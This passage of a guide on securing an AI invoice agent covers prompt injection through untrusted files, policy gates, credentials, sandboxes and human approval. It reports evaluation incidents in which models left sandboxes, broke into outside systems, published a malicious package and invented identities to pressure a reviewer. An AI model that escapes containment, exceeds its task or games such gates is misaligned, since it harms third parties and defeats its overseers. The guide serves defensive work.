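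They also found a less obvious failure, in which a sub-agent that couldn't find the requested data sometimes returned data for a nearby date or a different machine, and the main program continued anyway. An invoice program could similarly accept last month's statement in place of the one it requested, so it should check that the answer matches the request before using it.

The planner may also regain its flexibility dangerously, by letting untrusted text choose which tools to call. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies off, CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. This followed the rules of the design but gave control back to whoever wrote the file, and two attacks succeeded that way. A reviewer should reject any program in which text from a document selects the tool.

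A better solution is for the program to handle the cases it was written for and stop to ask a clerk about the rest. The clerk reads the email and gives a new instruction, which the planner uses to write a second program. The guarantee holds as long as the clerk doesn't simply paste in the supplier's text. The time this takes depends on how many bills are unusual, which the company can estimate from last year's bills.

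### Choosing a pattern

The choice depends on what the agent must read and whether that should affect what it does. One company will probably need several patterns.

| Task | Suitable pattern | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Show a clerk a standard report | Action selector | Nothing through the documents, which the model never reads |
| Send the finance director a monthly summary of unpaid bills | Plan then execute, with the recipient fixed | Distort the summary |
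| Sort the mailbox into bills, statements and other mail | Map-reduce, with one label per email | Get their own email mislabelled |
| Tell suppliers when they will be paid | Context minimisation, after the supplier logs in | Cause the wrong lookup among their own bills |
| Summarise a dispute for a clerk to read | Dual model, with links removed | Slant the summary |
| Pay a bill that matches an order | Code then execute, with policies on the account and amount | Trigger payment of a genuine order too early |
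| Pay a bill that has no order | Code then execute up to a draft, then a clerk | Put a false claim in front of the clerk |
| Settle a dispute by email | None of the six | Potentially anything the agent's tools allow |

A sensible approach is to start with the most restrictive pattern that can do the task and loosen it only if tests on old bills show that too much work goes to the clerks. For the last row, the company can let an ordinary agent read the whole correspondence and suggest a reply, as long as the agent has no tools for sending or paying and a person makes the decision.

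## Limiting what the agent is able to do

Separating instructions from data leaves gaps, so the company also needs limits that hold no matter what the model proposes. It can enforce them in five places: the list of tools, the credentials, the policy gate, the system the action affects, and the sandbox with its network connections. A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach.

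### What each layer catches

| Layer | Limit for the invoice agent | What it stops that the other layers may miss | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | No tool for changing bank details | Actions the company never wants from the agent, however the model words them | Anything a broad tool, such as a web browser, can do |
| Credentials | No standing right to pay | Use of the payment system by an unexpected route, such as its website | A wrong payment made with a valid credential |
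| Policy gate | Limits on vendor, amount and task | A permitted kind of action with forbidden details | Calls that don't pass through the gate, and false details that look normal |
| Affected system | The payment system's own limits | Payments that bypass the gate or come from another program | Payments within the limits that aren't part of the task |
| Sandbox and network | Connections only to listed addresses | Code and data transfers that nobody listed as an action | Harm done through a listed address |

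The easiest way to limit an agent is to remove a tool. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design for personal agents in which the model starts each turn with no working tools and loads only the groups it needs. This reduces accidents, although a model that has been tricked could presumably load another group. The design is stricter with helper agents, which get a fixed set of tools and can't request more.

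Of all the layers, companies most easily forget the affected system, because they assume it already enforces their rules. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested agents on simulated airline customer service, where some tools carry out any well-formed request, including cancellations that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of a cheap model's failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. When they repeated the test with retail tools that enforced their own rules, adding a gate made little difference.

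OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. The cap on payments therefore belongs in the payment system, even if the gate has the same cap. The company then has to make each change to the cap in two places, but a mistake in one no longer exposes the whole account.

### Permission for one action at a time

Companies often give an agent a single account with every permission it might need. This is fine for an agent with one narrow job. O'Reilly contrasts such an agent with a coding agent that summarises a file, writes code, runs it and queries company data in a single session, tasks that each carry a different risk. The invoice agent is also more general than it looks, because it tells suppliers when they will be paid, pays them, and reconciles the accounts at month end. A fixed set of permissions has to cover all three jobs, so the agent can release money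 even when it is only answering a question about a due date.

Fixed permissions also tend to be too broad. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for checking agents' actions as they happen, gives the examples of a calendar connection with administrator rights over a whole workspace and a tool for reading a database that can also write to it.

The alternative is to grant permission for each action when the agent proposes it, and to let that permission expire almost immediately. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, after reviewing 89 sources. In their view, the system has to establish that the right person authorised this particular action for this task, as well as that the agent holds a valid credential. They found few documented deployments that reliably trace every important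 action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and allow someone to contest it afterwards.

OpenAI describes how an agent can exchange a task token for a narrower credential. For a $3,200 bill from Brandt Paper, the exchange might work like this:

1. A clerk signs in and asks the agent to process invoice 118. An identity service issues a task token that records the clerk, the running copy of the agent, the task and an expiry time, such as 30 minutes. The token cannot move money.
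2. The model proposes to pay Brandt Paper $3,200 for invoice 118.
3. The harness sends the proposal and the token to the policy gate, which applies the payment rules and checks that the payment is part of the task.
4. A credential service exchanges the token for a credential that works only in the payment system, for this one payment, and expires after 60 seconds.
5. The harness presents the credential to the payment system, which checks that it matches the request, pays, and marks it as used.

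The model never sees the credential, so no email can trick it into revealing one. A thief who copied the task token couldn't use it from another computer, because the token is tied to one running copy of the agent. The exchange also solves the problem of the lapsing subscription. The vendor and amount would pass the payment rules, but the credential service would refuse because a new contract is not part of processing invoice 118. OpenAI recommends that the agent then pause and ask for a decision instead of quietly getting wider access.

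The task's limits have to come from the clerk or from a fixed template. If the model wrote them after reading the bill, text in the bill could lead it to set wider limits. When no clerk is present overnight, a scheduler can use the narrowest suitable template to issue a separate token for each bill.

Some payment systems accept only a general credential that allows any payment. The company can then keep that credential in a separate program that checks each of the agent's requests and makes the payment itself. This restricts the agent as a narrow credential would, but the program becomes a very attractive target, so it should be small and run on a machine that the agent can reach only by sending payment requests.

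### The invoice agent's gate

The gate checks a proposed payment and returns one of three results. The first three rules below follow O'Reilly's example, and the fourth limits how much the agent can pay in a day without human involvement.

```
pay(vendor, account, invoice, amount)

if vendor is not in the approved registry  -> reject
if amount > $50,000                        -> reject
if amount > $10,000                        -> hold for a person
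if today's total without a person
   + amount > $50,000                      -> hold for a person
otherwise                                  -> pay, and add amount

to today's total
```

Suppose the agent has already paid out $12,400 today without human approval. It now proposes three more payments to Brandt Paper, an approved vendor, but the bank details on the last one belong to a thief.

| Rule | $3,200, ordinary bill | $1.2 million | $9,000, altered bank details |
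|---|---|---|---|
| Approved vendor | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| At most $50,000 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Person above $10,000 | Not needed | Not reached | Not needed |
| Daily total | $15,600, passes | Not reached | $24,600, passes |
| Result | The gate pays | The gate rejects it and tells a clerk | The gate pays the thief |

The gate stops the $1.2 million payment whether an attacker, a misread decimal point or a faulty model caused it. It lets the $9,000 through because no rule checks the account. The rules confirm that the company does business with Brandt Paper and that the amount is unremarkable, but not that the money will reach Brandt Paper or that the company owes it.

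The right fix depends on how the account details changed. If the model copied the account number from an email, the company can remove the number from the call and have the gate look it up in the vendor records. If someone altered the vendor record, that lookup would return the thief's account. The company could then add a fifth rule that holds any payment to an account changed in the past 30 days until a clerk has called the supplier on the phone number on file before the change. With both fixes, the $9,000 payment would be held until a clerk makes that call.

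Some false payments would still get through. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated a fully compromised model behind gates of increasing strictness. The attacks that got past the strictest gates were permitted actions with false or harmful content, such as an untrue report or an email containing a malicious link. The researchers conclude that closer checks on a call's details can't stop these attacks. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is a bill from a genuine supplier, payable to its genuine account, for paper that never arrived.

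The daily total limits losses that no other rule catches. If the agent mistook old statements for new bills, as in the earlier example, and had paid nothing else that day, it could make five payments of $9,000, or $45,000, before a sixth had to wait for a clerk. But the rule limits only how much the agent can lose each day, and the loss could reach $1 million if nobody noticed the problem for twenty working days.

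Several details determine whether the rules work as intended:

- The gate should add an amount to the daily total before it releases the payment. Otherwise two simultaneous payments could each pass by reading the old total.
- A rolling 24 hours is safer than a calendar day, which would allow $50,000 just before midnight and another $50,000 just after.
- The gate should add up all payments for the same invoice, so that the agent can't pay an $18,000 bill as two payments of $9,000.
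- If the gate itself crashes, it should block the payment. The gates that Reddy and colleagues tested allow the action instead, to avoid blocking legitimate work, and that would be a poor choice for money.

It is less clear how much information about a rejection the gate should give the agent. Reddy and colleagues' gate returns a reason, so the agent can correct a mistake. But an agent following an attacker's instructions can also use the reason, for instance to propose an amount just below the limit. For payments, a sensible compromise is to give the clerk the full reason and tell the agent only that the bill needs review.

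The gate also has to be where the agent can't bypass it. Errico describes four options: a gateway between the agent and its tools, code inside the agent's own software, a monitor in the operating system, and a check that the tool's supplier builds in. Code inside the agent's software is easy to add but the easiest to bypass. An operating system monitor can detect every connection but can't identify what a payment is for. For payments, the best choice is probably a gateway that provides the only working route to the payment system.

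### Why actions have to arrive as structured calls

The gate can apply its rules only because the vendor and the amount arrive in separate, labelled fields. If the model instead wrote "please settle up with Brandt", only another language model could reliably work out whom to pay and how much, and the result would again depend on a model's reading of a sentence.

Emails will still contain requests such as "wire them their balance". O'Reilly lets the model extract an amount from the email, but the extraction cannot authorise anything. The gate compares the amount with the balance in the company's records, so a misreading leads to a rejection or a question for the clerk.

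Labelled fields aren't enough if the gate's checks on them are too loose. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote 33 variants of harmful calls, many of them disguised, and tested them against different kinds of gate. A gate that checked only the tool's name allowed 27, and one with simple checks on the fields allowed 18. Stricter checks reduced the number to 6, and permissions tied to the task, combined with a rule about confidential data, reduced it to 1. A simple check might treat an amount as text instead of a number, or miss a second recipient in a field meant for one. The simple and strict checks performed about the same against attackers who didn't try such variants, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

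The researchers also tried the strictest gate with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. In 156 attempts each, the models proposed the attacker's action 64% and 84% of the time, and the gate let through 1.3% and 7.7%. The models are weak by current standards and the attacks were fixed in advance, but the result illustrates the main advantage of a gate, which is that it can protect a company even when the model is easily fooled.

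Some actions, such as the clicks of an agent that works through a screen, can't be described in useful fields. A gate can also decide whether the agent may run a script, but Fokou acknowledges that *PARALLAX* checks the command that starts a script, not the script's contents. In these cases the company has to rely on the affected system and the sandbox.

### Whether a second model should judge

Rules also can't settle every question about a well-structured call. Whether a notice of new bank details is fraudulent may depend on its tone, its timing and the supplier's past emails. A second model can assess these for every payment, which a clerk cannot. But O'Reilly's objection that the same trick can fool both models still applies. The second model can also answer the same question differently on different days, which makes its decisions hard to audit.

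Fokou's tests give evidence both for and against using a model as judge. *PARALLAX* checks an action against fixed rules, then with a pattern matcher and a small classifier, then with a model acting as judge, and finally asks a person. Out of 280 harmful actions, the fixed rules resolved 43, the pattern matcher and classifier 163, and the judge 73, which would be a lot to leave to people. But with the default settings, three attacks succeeded, and the judge had approved all three, including a file deletion it rated low-risk. The judge is given only the proposed action, not the conversation, which makes it harder to mislead but leaves it with less information for deciding whether the action fits the task.

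There is little evidence on how well such checks hold up against a persistent attacker. In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, marking untrusted text and adding a detector reduced the share of attacks obeyed to 12% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger. Every defence of this kind eventually failed in their simulation, but it assumed that the defences weaken with each attempt, and the larger model's results did not fit that assumption.

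Most of the disagreement goes away if the judge can only make a decision stricter. The judge can send a payment that the rules allow to a clerk, but it can't approve one that the rules reject, so an attacker who fools the judge still can't get a rejected payment through.

The remaining drawback is false alarms. At its strictest settings, *PARALLAX* stopped all 280 attacks but also blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of these blocks and the judge caused 4. At the default settings, it blocked none of the legitimate actions.

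### What the sandbox and network let through

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models had attacked or interfered with real systems during security evaluations. Testers in these evaluations ask a model to break into simulated computers, often with some safeguards switched off. The incidents show how containment fails under pressure from a capable model, but they are weak evidence of how often an invoice agent would misbehave.

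On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access and had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The environment allowed a connection to an internal service for installing software, and the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that agents had first reached the internet through the same service on 26 May. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, but agents were online again by 8 July. From 10 July they used their access against Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An OpenAI alert on 19 July led to the discovery of this activity.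 OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Anthropic then reviewed its own records of 141,006 runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of these runs Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The most serious case exposed credentials and several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

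Anthropic's September paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), adds a fourth incident from January that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. In all four incidents, the model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also broken into a real website during tests at the same partner, Irregular, because of a similar misconfiguration.

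The UK case was different because the testers had intended the agents to have internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused to accept it. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no resulting real-world harm.

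These cases call for different remedies. Anthropic and Irregular stated a boundary but had nothing to enforce it. OpenAI enforced one, but the agents got around it through a permitted service. AISI's sandbox held, and the agents did not try to break out of it, but they went beyond their task, which was to attack only the simulated network. No technical control limited what they did online, and nobody had told them how they were allowed to use the internet.

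A company can test for connections that someone left open. Each time *PARALLAX* starts, it attempts several actions that should fail, such as contacting an unauthorised address, and does not run if any of them succeeds. A test like this would probably have caught the misconfiguration at Irregular, but it would not have caught OpenAI's problem, because the direct route to the internet was closed. To reduce the risk from indirect routes, a company has to treat every service the agent can reach as part of the boundary, keep it patched, and limit what it can forward.

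In the UK case, the remedy is to allow access only to a list of permitted destinations, rather than choosing between full internet access and none. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and has since added them to evaluations of this kind. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October, after tightening internet access and adding monitoring during runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing.

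The invoice agent only needs to connect to the mail server, the vendor and order records, the payment system and the company that supplies the model. The sandbox can block everything else. The software that opens attachments needs no network access, so it can run in a separate sandbox where a malicious PDF can't send data anywhere. The mail server is the weak point because the agent has to use it and could email the supplier list to anyone. Network filtering can't distinguish such an email from an ordinary reply, so the gate has to check the recipient.

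According to OpenAI's report, its models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another while looking for ways around the restrictions. An agent that can neither finish its task nor give up may try things that its operator never considered. The invoice agent should therefore always be able to return a bill to a clerk, and the company should count that as an acceptable result when it measures the agent's performance.

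### Permissions that go stale, combine or grow

A limit that is correct on the first day can become wrong without anyone changing the gate. Credentials are the simplest case. When the company withdraws an agent's access, a credential it issued earlier may keep working until it expires. Someone could misuse an eight-hour credential for most of a working day, but a 60-second credential for at most a minute. OpenAI advises checking that old credentials have stopped working, because blocking new ones does not cancel those already issued.

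The lists behind the rules also go out of date, as Salesforce's list of approved domains did. An approved vendor can go out of business or change owners and still remain in the registry for years. The company could have the gate hold payments to any vendor it hasn't paid for a year. This would send a few extra bills to the clerks and put many unused entries out of an attacker's reach.

Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. Errico's example is an agent that is allowed to read a confidential file and to send email. Each action complies with the rules, but an agent that reads the file and then sends an email may have leaked it. For the invoice agent, two such pairs are changing bank details and then paying, and looking up what other suppliers charge and then replying to a supplier.

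A company can review the pairs of actions by hand if the list is short. The eight actions in the earlier inventory make 28 pairs, but twenty actions would make 190, and some harmful sequences involve three steps or more. The alternative is a gate that bases its decisions on what the agent has already done. Once the agent has looked up other suppliers' prices, for instance, the gate could hold all emails to outsiders until the task ends. Errico's specification works this way, and allows the gate to postpone a decision when it has too little information.

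A gate that tracks only one session can't detect a combination that develops over several sessions or agents. One agent might save the prices in a note, and another might email the note the next day. Labels that travel with the data help, as they do in CaMeL, but only if every agent and storage system preserves them. Surapani and colleagues list limits on accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems in the field. Until there is a general solution, the most dependable remedy is to split a dangerous pair of actions between two agents, or between an agent and a person.

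Updates can also give an agent new abilities. New tools are fairly easy to catch, because the gate can reject any tool name not in its rules. A new field in a familiar tool is easier to overlook. If an update adds a currency field to the payment tool and the gate ignores it, a payment of 9,000 pounds passes as though it were $9,000. The gate should therefore reject calls with unfamiliar fields, even though some harmless updates will then interrupt payments until someone reviews them. OpenAI also recommends an emergency switch for any tool that turns out to be dangerous.

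### What the limits cost

Fixed rules add almost no delay. *AgentWall* (2026), a safety layer for agents on personal computers, averaged 0.2 milliseconds per decision, though in a test of only about ten actions. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) checked 2,975 tool calls against recorded information about the agent's surroundings in under a millisecond each. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) stayed below a millisecond for local tools even with cryptographic signatures on each step.

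Having a model do the checking takes much longer. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) has a second model review every step and either allow it, ask a person or refuse. Each review took 1.57 seconds, on top of the 3.75 seconds the agent needed per step.

| System | Kind of check | Added delay per action |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentWall* | Fixed rules | 0.2 ms on average |
| *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* | Fixed rules applied to recorded information | Under 1 ms |
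| *Authenticated Workflows* | Fixed rules and signatures | Under 1 ms |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | The same, plus a model | 150 to 500 ms more |
| Fokou | Fixed rules | Under 1 ms |
| Fokou | Pattern matcher and small classifier | 1.9 s (median) |
| Fokou | Model as judge | 2.1 s (median) |
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | Model reviewing every step | 1.57 s |

Fokou attributes most of the classifier's delay to the way the software loads it and expects a later version to take less than 50 milliseconds. At 1.57 seconds per step, a model's review adds about 16 seconds to a bill that takes ten tool calls and 79 seconds to a reconciliation that takes fifty. A clerk waiting for an answer will notice this delay, though nobody will during an overnight run. The company can avoid most of it by having the model review only actions that change something.

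Stricter network controls also slow people down. OpenAI said in its first disclosure that the controls it introduced after the July incident came "at the cost of research velocity". They will slow an accounts department less than a research laboratory, because its agent needs few connections and those rarely change.

Writing and maintaining the rules probably costs more than running them. Fokou says a typical policy file has 50 to 200 rules. If each rule takes two hours to write, review and test, that is 100 to 400 hours before any maintenance. The invoice agent's gate would be smaller, since the agent has few tools that change anything. Testing is essential because Fokou's first set of rules failed to protect several kinds of sensitive files, and only the test attacks revealed the gaps. The 98.9% success rate is for the rules as improved after those tests, so it may overstate how well they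 would work against new attacks.

Rules can also block things they should allow. Reddy and colleagues checked how often each of their gates was right to block something. One gate was right all 161 times, while another was right only 5% of the time. In an accounts department, a gate like the second would mostly delay honest suppliers, and the clerks would soon stop taking its warnings seriously.

Good rules can improve the agent's work as well as protect it, because an agent whose mistake is blocked can try something else. In the airline tests, the gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat test found almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test. Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from the gate that was always right. A company that can write only a few rules would therefore do well to start with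 the one or two mistakes its agent makes most often.

Fixed rules are also quick to test against past work, because they always give the same answer for the same facts. The company can restore last year's vendor records and run all of last year's payments through a new version of the gate. At a millisecond each, 12,000 payments take about 12 seconds. The clerks then need to check only the payments for which the old and new versions give different answers.

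## Human approval, stopping and undoing

The gate in the last section holds some payments for a person to approve, which protects the company only if that person notices when a payment is wrong. People are bad at noticing problems when an agent asks them for approval often. The company therefore has to pick a small number of decisions for people, show them the information they need to decide, and make as many of the agent's other actions as possible reversible.

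### Where a person should decide

A person should decide before the agent does anything irreversible, costly or legally binding. Any one of these is enough to require approval. Renewing the document-signing subscription might cost only $1,200, well within the payment limit, and the company might get a refund if it complained quickly. OpenAI would still send the renewal to a person, because signing a contract has legal consequences. The request also has to reach someone authorized to sign contracts for the company, which an accounts clerk usually isn't.

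The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agent can still ask for help when it is unsure, but only in addition to seeking approval for those actions.

The company can start that list from its inventory of actions, which already records what it could undo. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of action and suggest a policy for each. The invoice examples are not from the paper.

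| Class | What recovery takes | Invoice example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Look up an order | Act |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Edit a draft payment | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Overpay a supplier that has agreed to credit the difference | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
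| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Pay the wrong account, where the bank may or may not help | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Impossible | Email one supplier's prices to another | Never without a person |

The class depends on the action and its circumstances, so one tool can fall into several classes. Sorting is also difficult. When Sufi rated 148 tools with AI suggestions, only 75 of the ratings matched the project's own draft, and 67 were stricter. A company should probably use the stricter class until someone has tested the recovery. It also has to judge severity separately, because even a reversible mistake can do damage before anyone reverses it.

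Irreversible actions have been rare so far. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified about a million tool calls made by customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where actions are often easy to undo, so the irreversible share is likely to be higher for an invoice agent.

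### Approving an action, a plan or a result

In the simplest design, the agent stops before each action, such as a payment or an email, and a clerk approves or refuses it. This gives the clerk the most control in theory, but the clerk may have to judge hundreds of requests a day with little context for each.

With plan approval, the clerk reviews all the intended work at once. The agent might propose to pay 40 matched bills totalling $61,300 and hold three others, and the clerk can strike out a line before approving the rest. Anthropic added a mode like this to its coding agent because users stopped paying attention to repeated prompts. After the clerk approves a plan, the gate has to check each payment against the approved list, because otherwise the agent could make payments the clerk didn't approve. A plan can't cover unexpected cases, so anything outside it needs a new decision.

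Users seem to examine plans more carefully than single permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approve 97% of single prompts but reject 39% of plans. Some rejections are probably just requests for a different approach, and nobody has reported how many harmful plans users approve.

A person can watch the agent work or review its results afterwards, rather than approve each action first. Programmers move toward this with experience. Anthropic found that newer users let its coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%, which suggests that experienced users were still paying attention. For the invoice agent, later review suits matching and drafting, but it can't stop an email that has already been sent.

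### How well people review

In the largest experiment on approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

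The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than a clerk who might have to explain a missing payment. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated reviewer. But low stakes alone would not explain why the testers got worse as the session went on.

People did better, though still not well, on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the excess ones. In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and passed all seven excess ones to the participants, who blocked 53.9%. Many of the excess actions looked helpful, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading bank transactions to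 plan a trip budget.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two thirds of the excess actions they saw. The difference from the first group was statistically reliable, but Yan had added some participants to the third group without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. It still gives little support to the idea that writing the rules makes people stricter.

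Reviewers of agents' code also become more lenient over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% in each reviewer's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the trust, but Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. The drop in comments fits habituation better than improvement does, but doesn't prove it.

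A company can check whether its own clerks are still reviewing requests carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise for more complicated requests. It also recommends rotating reviewers and having them regularly do the work without AI. The company could go further and copy Anthropic's test by adding a fake request with an obvious error to the queue each week and keeping it out of the payment system. The share of fake requests the clerks catch would show whether the approval step still works.

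### What the reviewer has to see

Users can catch only the problems that an approval request shows them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents working with files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect, so a user who approved a routine-looking setup script also approved whatever it contained.

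OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They conclude that a request should also show whether the action can be reversed, distinguish what the agent is allowed to do from what the user meant, and let the user refuse one action without ruling out the whole approach. For an $18,000 bill, the clerk might see this:

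```
Action:    pay Brandt Paper $18,000 for invoice 131
Account:   ends 4471, changed 6 days ago (before: 9020)
Order:     2207, $18,000, goods not yet received
Task:      "process this week's bills" (M. Ortiz, 9:14)
If wrong:  can be cancelled until 4 pm tomorrow
Choices:   pay / edit / refuse / hold this supplier
```

The account line and the order line each give the clerk a reason to stop. Ordinary software should fill in these lines from the company's records. If the agent wrote the summary, an attacker who had misled the agent could also mislead the clerk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's work on traps for agents for this risk.

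Commercial products already offer the "edit" choice. The Singapore Consensus describes how Amazon's agent service can return control to a person, who changes the details before the action runs. It also reports that the major platforms have converged on pausing the agent, presenting structured information, and resuming only after an explicit, recorded decision. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may only mean that the user is tired, so the software should not treat a run of approvals as standing permission.

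### How much a person can approve

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one properly. Approving every action would take 100 hours a day, the work of about thirteen full-time clerks. Approving only the riskiest 5% would take five hours.

The number of harmful actions caught then depends on how the company picks the 5%. Suppose ten of the day's actions are harmful: three overpayments above $10,000, three smaller payments to altered accounts, two emails that disclose prices, one false "paid" entry, and one payment of a modest bill from a genuine supplier for advice it never gave. Suppose also that clerks catch 60% of the harmful actions they see, which is about the rate for Yan's participants when they had to approve every action.

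| What the clerks review | Harmful actions they see | Caught on average | Missed on average | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 5% with the largest amounts | 3 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 5 |
| The 5% that are hardest to undo, use changed details or disclose data | 9 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Everything | 10 | 6 | 4 | 100 |

A threshold based on money ranks the emails and the false entry last because they have no amount. The better rule catches three times as many problems with the same amount of human review. Both rules miss the bill for advice because it looks like any other small bill.

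The last row is too optimistic, since nobody stays attentive through hundreds of decisions. If clerks reviewing everything caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they would catch one or two of the ten. They might also take less than 100 hours. Yan's participants took 142 seconds to make 18 decisions, about eight seconds each, and at that speed 2,000 approvals would take only 4.4 hours. A manager looking at the timesheets could conclude that full approval costs little.

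Sending people more requests can therefore make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. When the guard sent 64% of a deliberately difficult set of actions for review, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent every action, 57% got through. These figures follow from the assumption that reviewers tire and were not measured on real people, but the experiments above make the assumption plausible.

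Attackers can also exploit this. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones, and a guard that escalated most routine actions let it through 40% of the time. A fraudster could send an accounts department dozens of small disputes before sending a forged bill. Limiting how many requests from one supplier reach a clerk would make that harder.

Automated review can keep the queue short. The software company Cursor reports that its reviewing model blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and returns an explanation to the agent, which can often find a safer approach. About 7% of conversations lead to an interruption. For payments, the model should only add cases to the clerk's queue, for the reasons given in the last section.

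The company should also check a random sample of the actions the threshold lets through. Checking one percent of the remaining 1,900 actions would mean 19 checks a day, which would take just under an hour. If the company found no errors in 20 working days, it could be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.8% of these actions are wrong. That could still be 15 a day, so sampling can show that the threshold is badly placed but can't be relied on to catch rare fraud.

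### Drafts, delays and snapshots

An action is easiest to undo before it takes effect. The agent can prepare payments as drafts and put changes to vendor records in a staging area, so that a clerk or a program can check them before they go live. With delayed settlement, the agent submits a payment today and the payment system releases it at 4 pm tomorrow, so anyone who spots a problem before then can cancel it. The delay has to come before the money leaves the company's bank, because cancelling afterwards depends on other people.

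Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for exactly undoing a change that has already taken effect. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its operator must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of the earlier state, can also erase legitimate later changes. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a legitimate edit elsewhere in it, and then restored the snapshot. The legitimate edit disappeared in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the changes removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In the invoice system, restoring last night's vendor records would remove one bad bank account along with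 every correction the staff had made since.

### Repeating safely and compensating

An agent can also cause trouble by repeating an action that already succeeded. Suppose it sends a payment and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. It can't tell whether the payment went through, so if it tries again, it may pay the supplier twice. *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists duplicated irreversible actions after a restart among the most serious failures of long-running agents.

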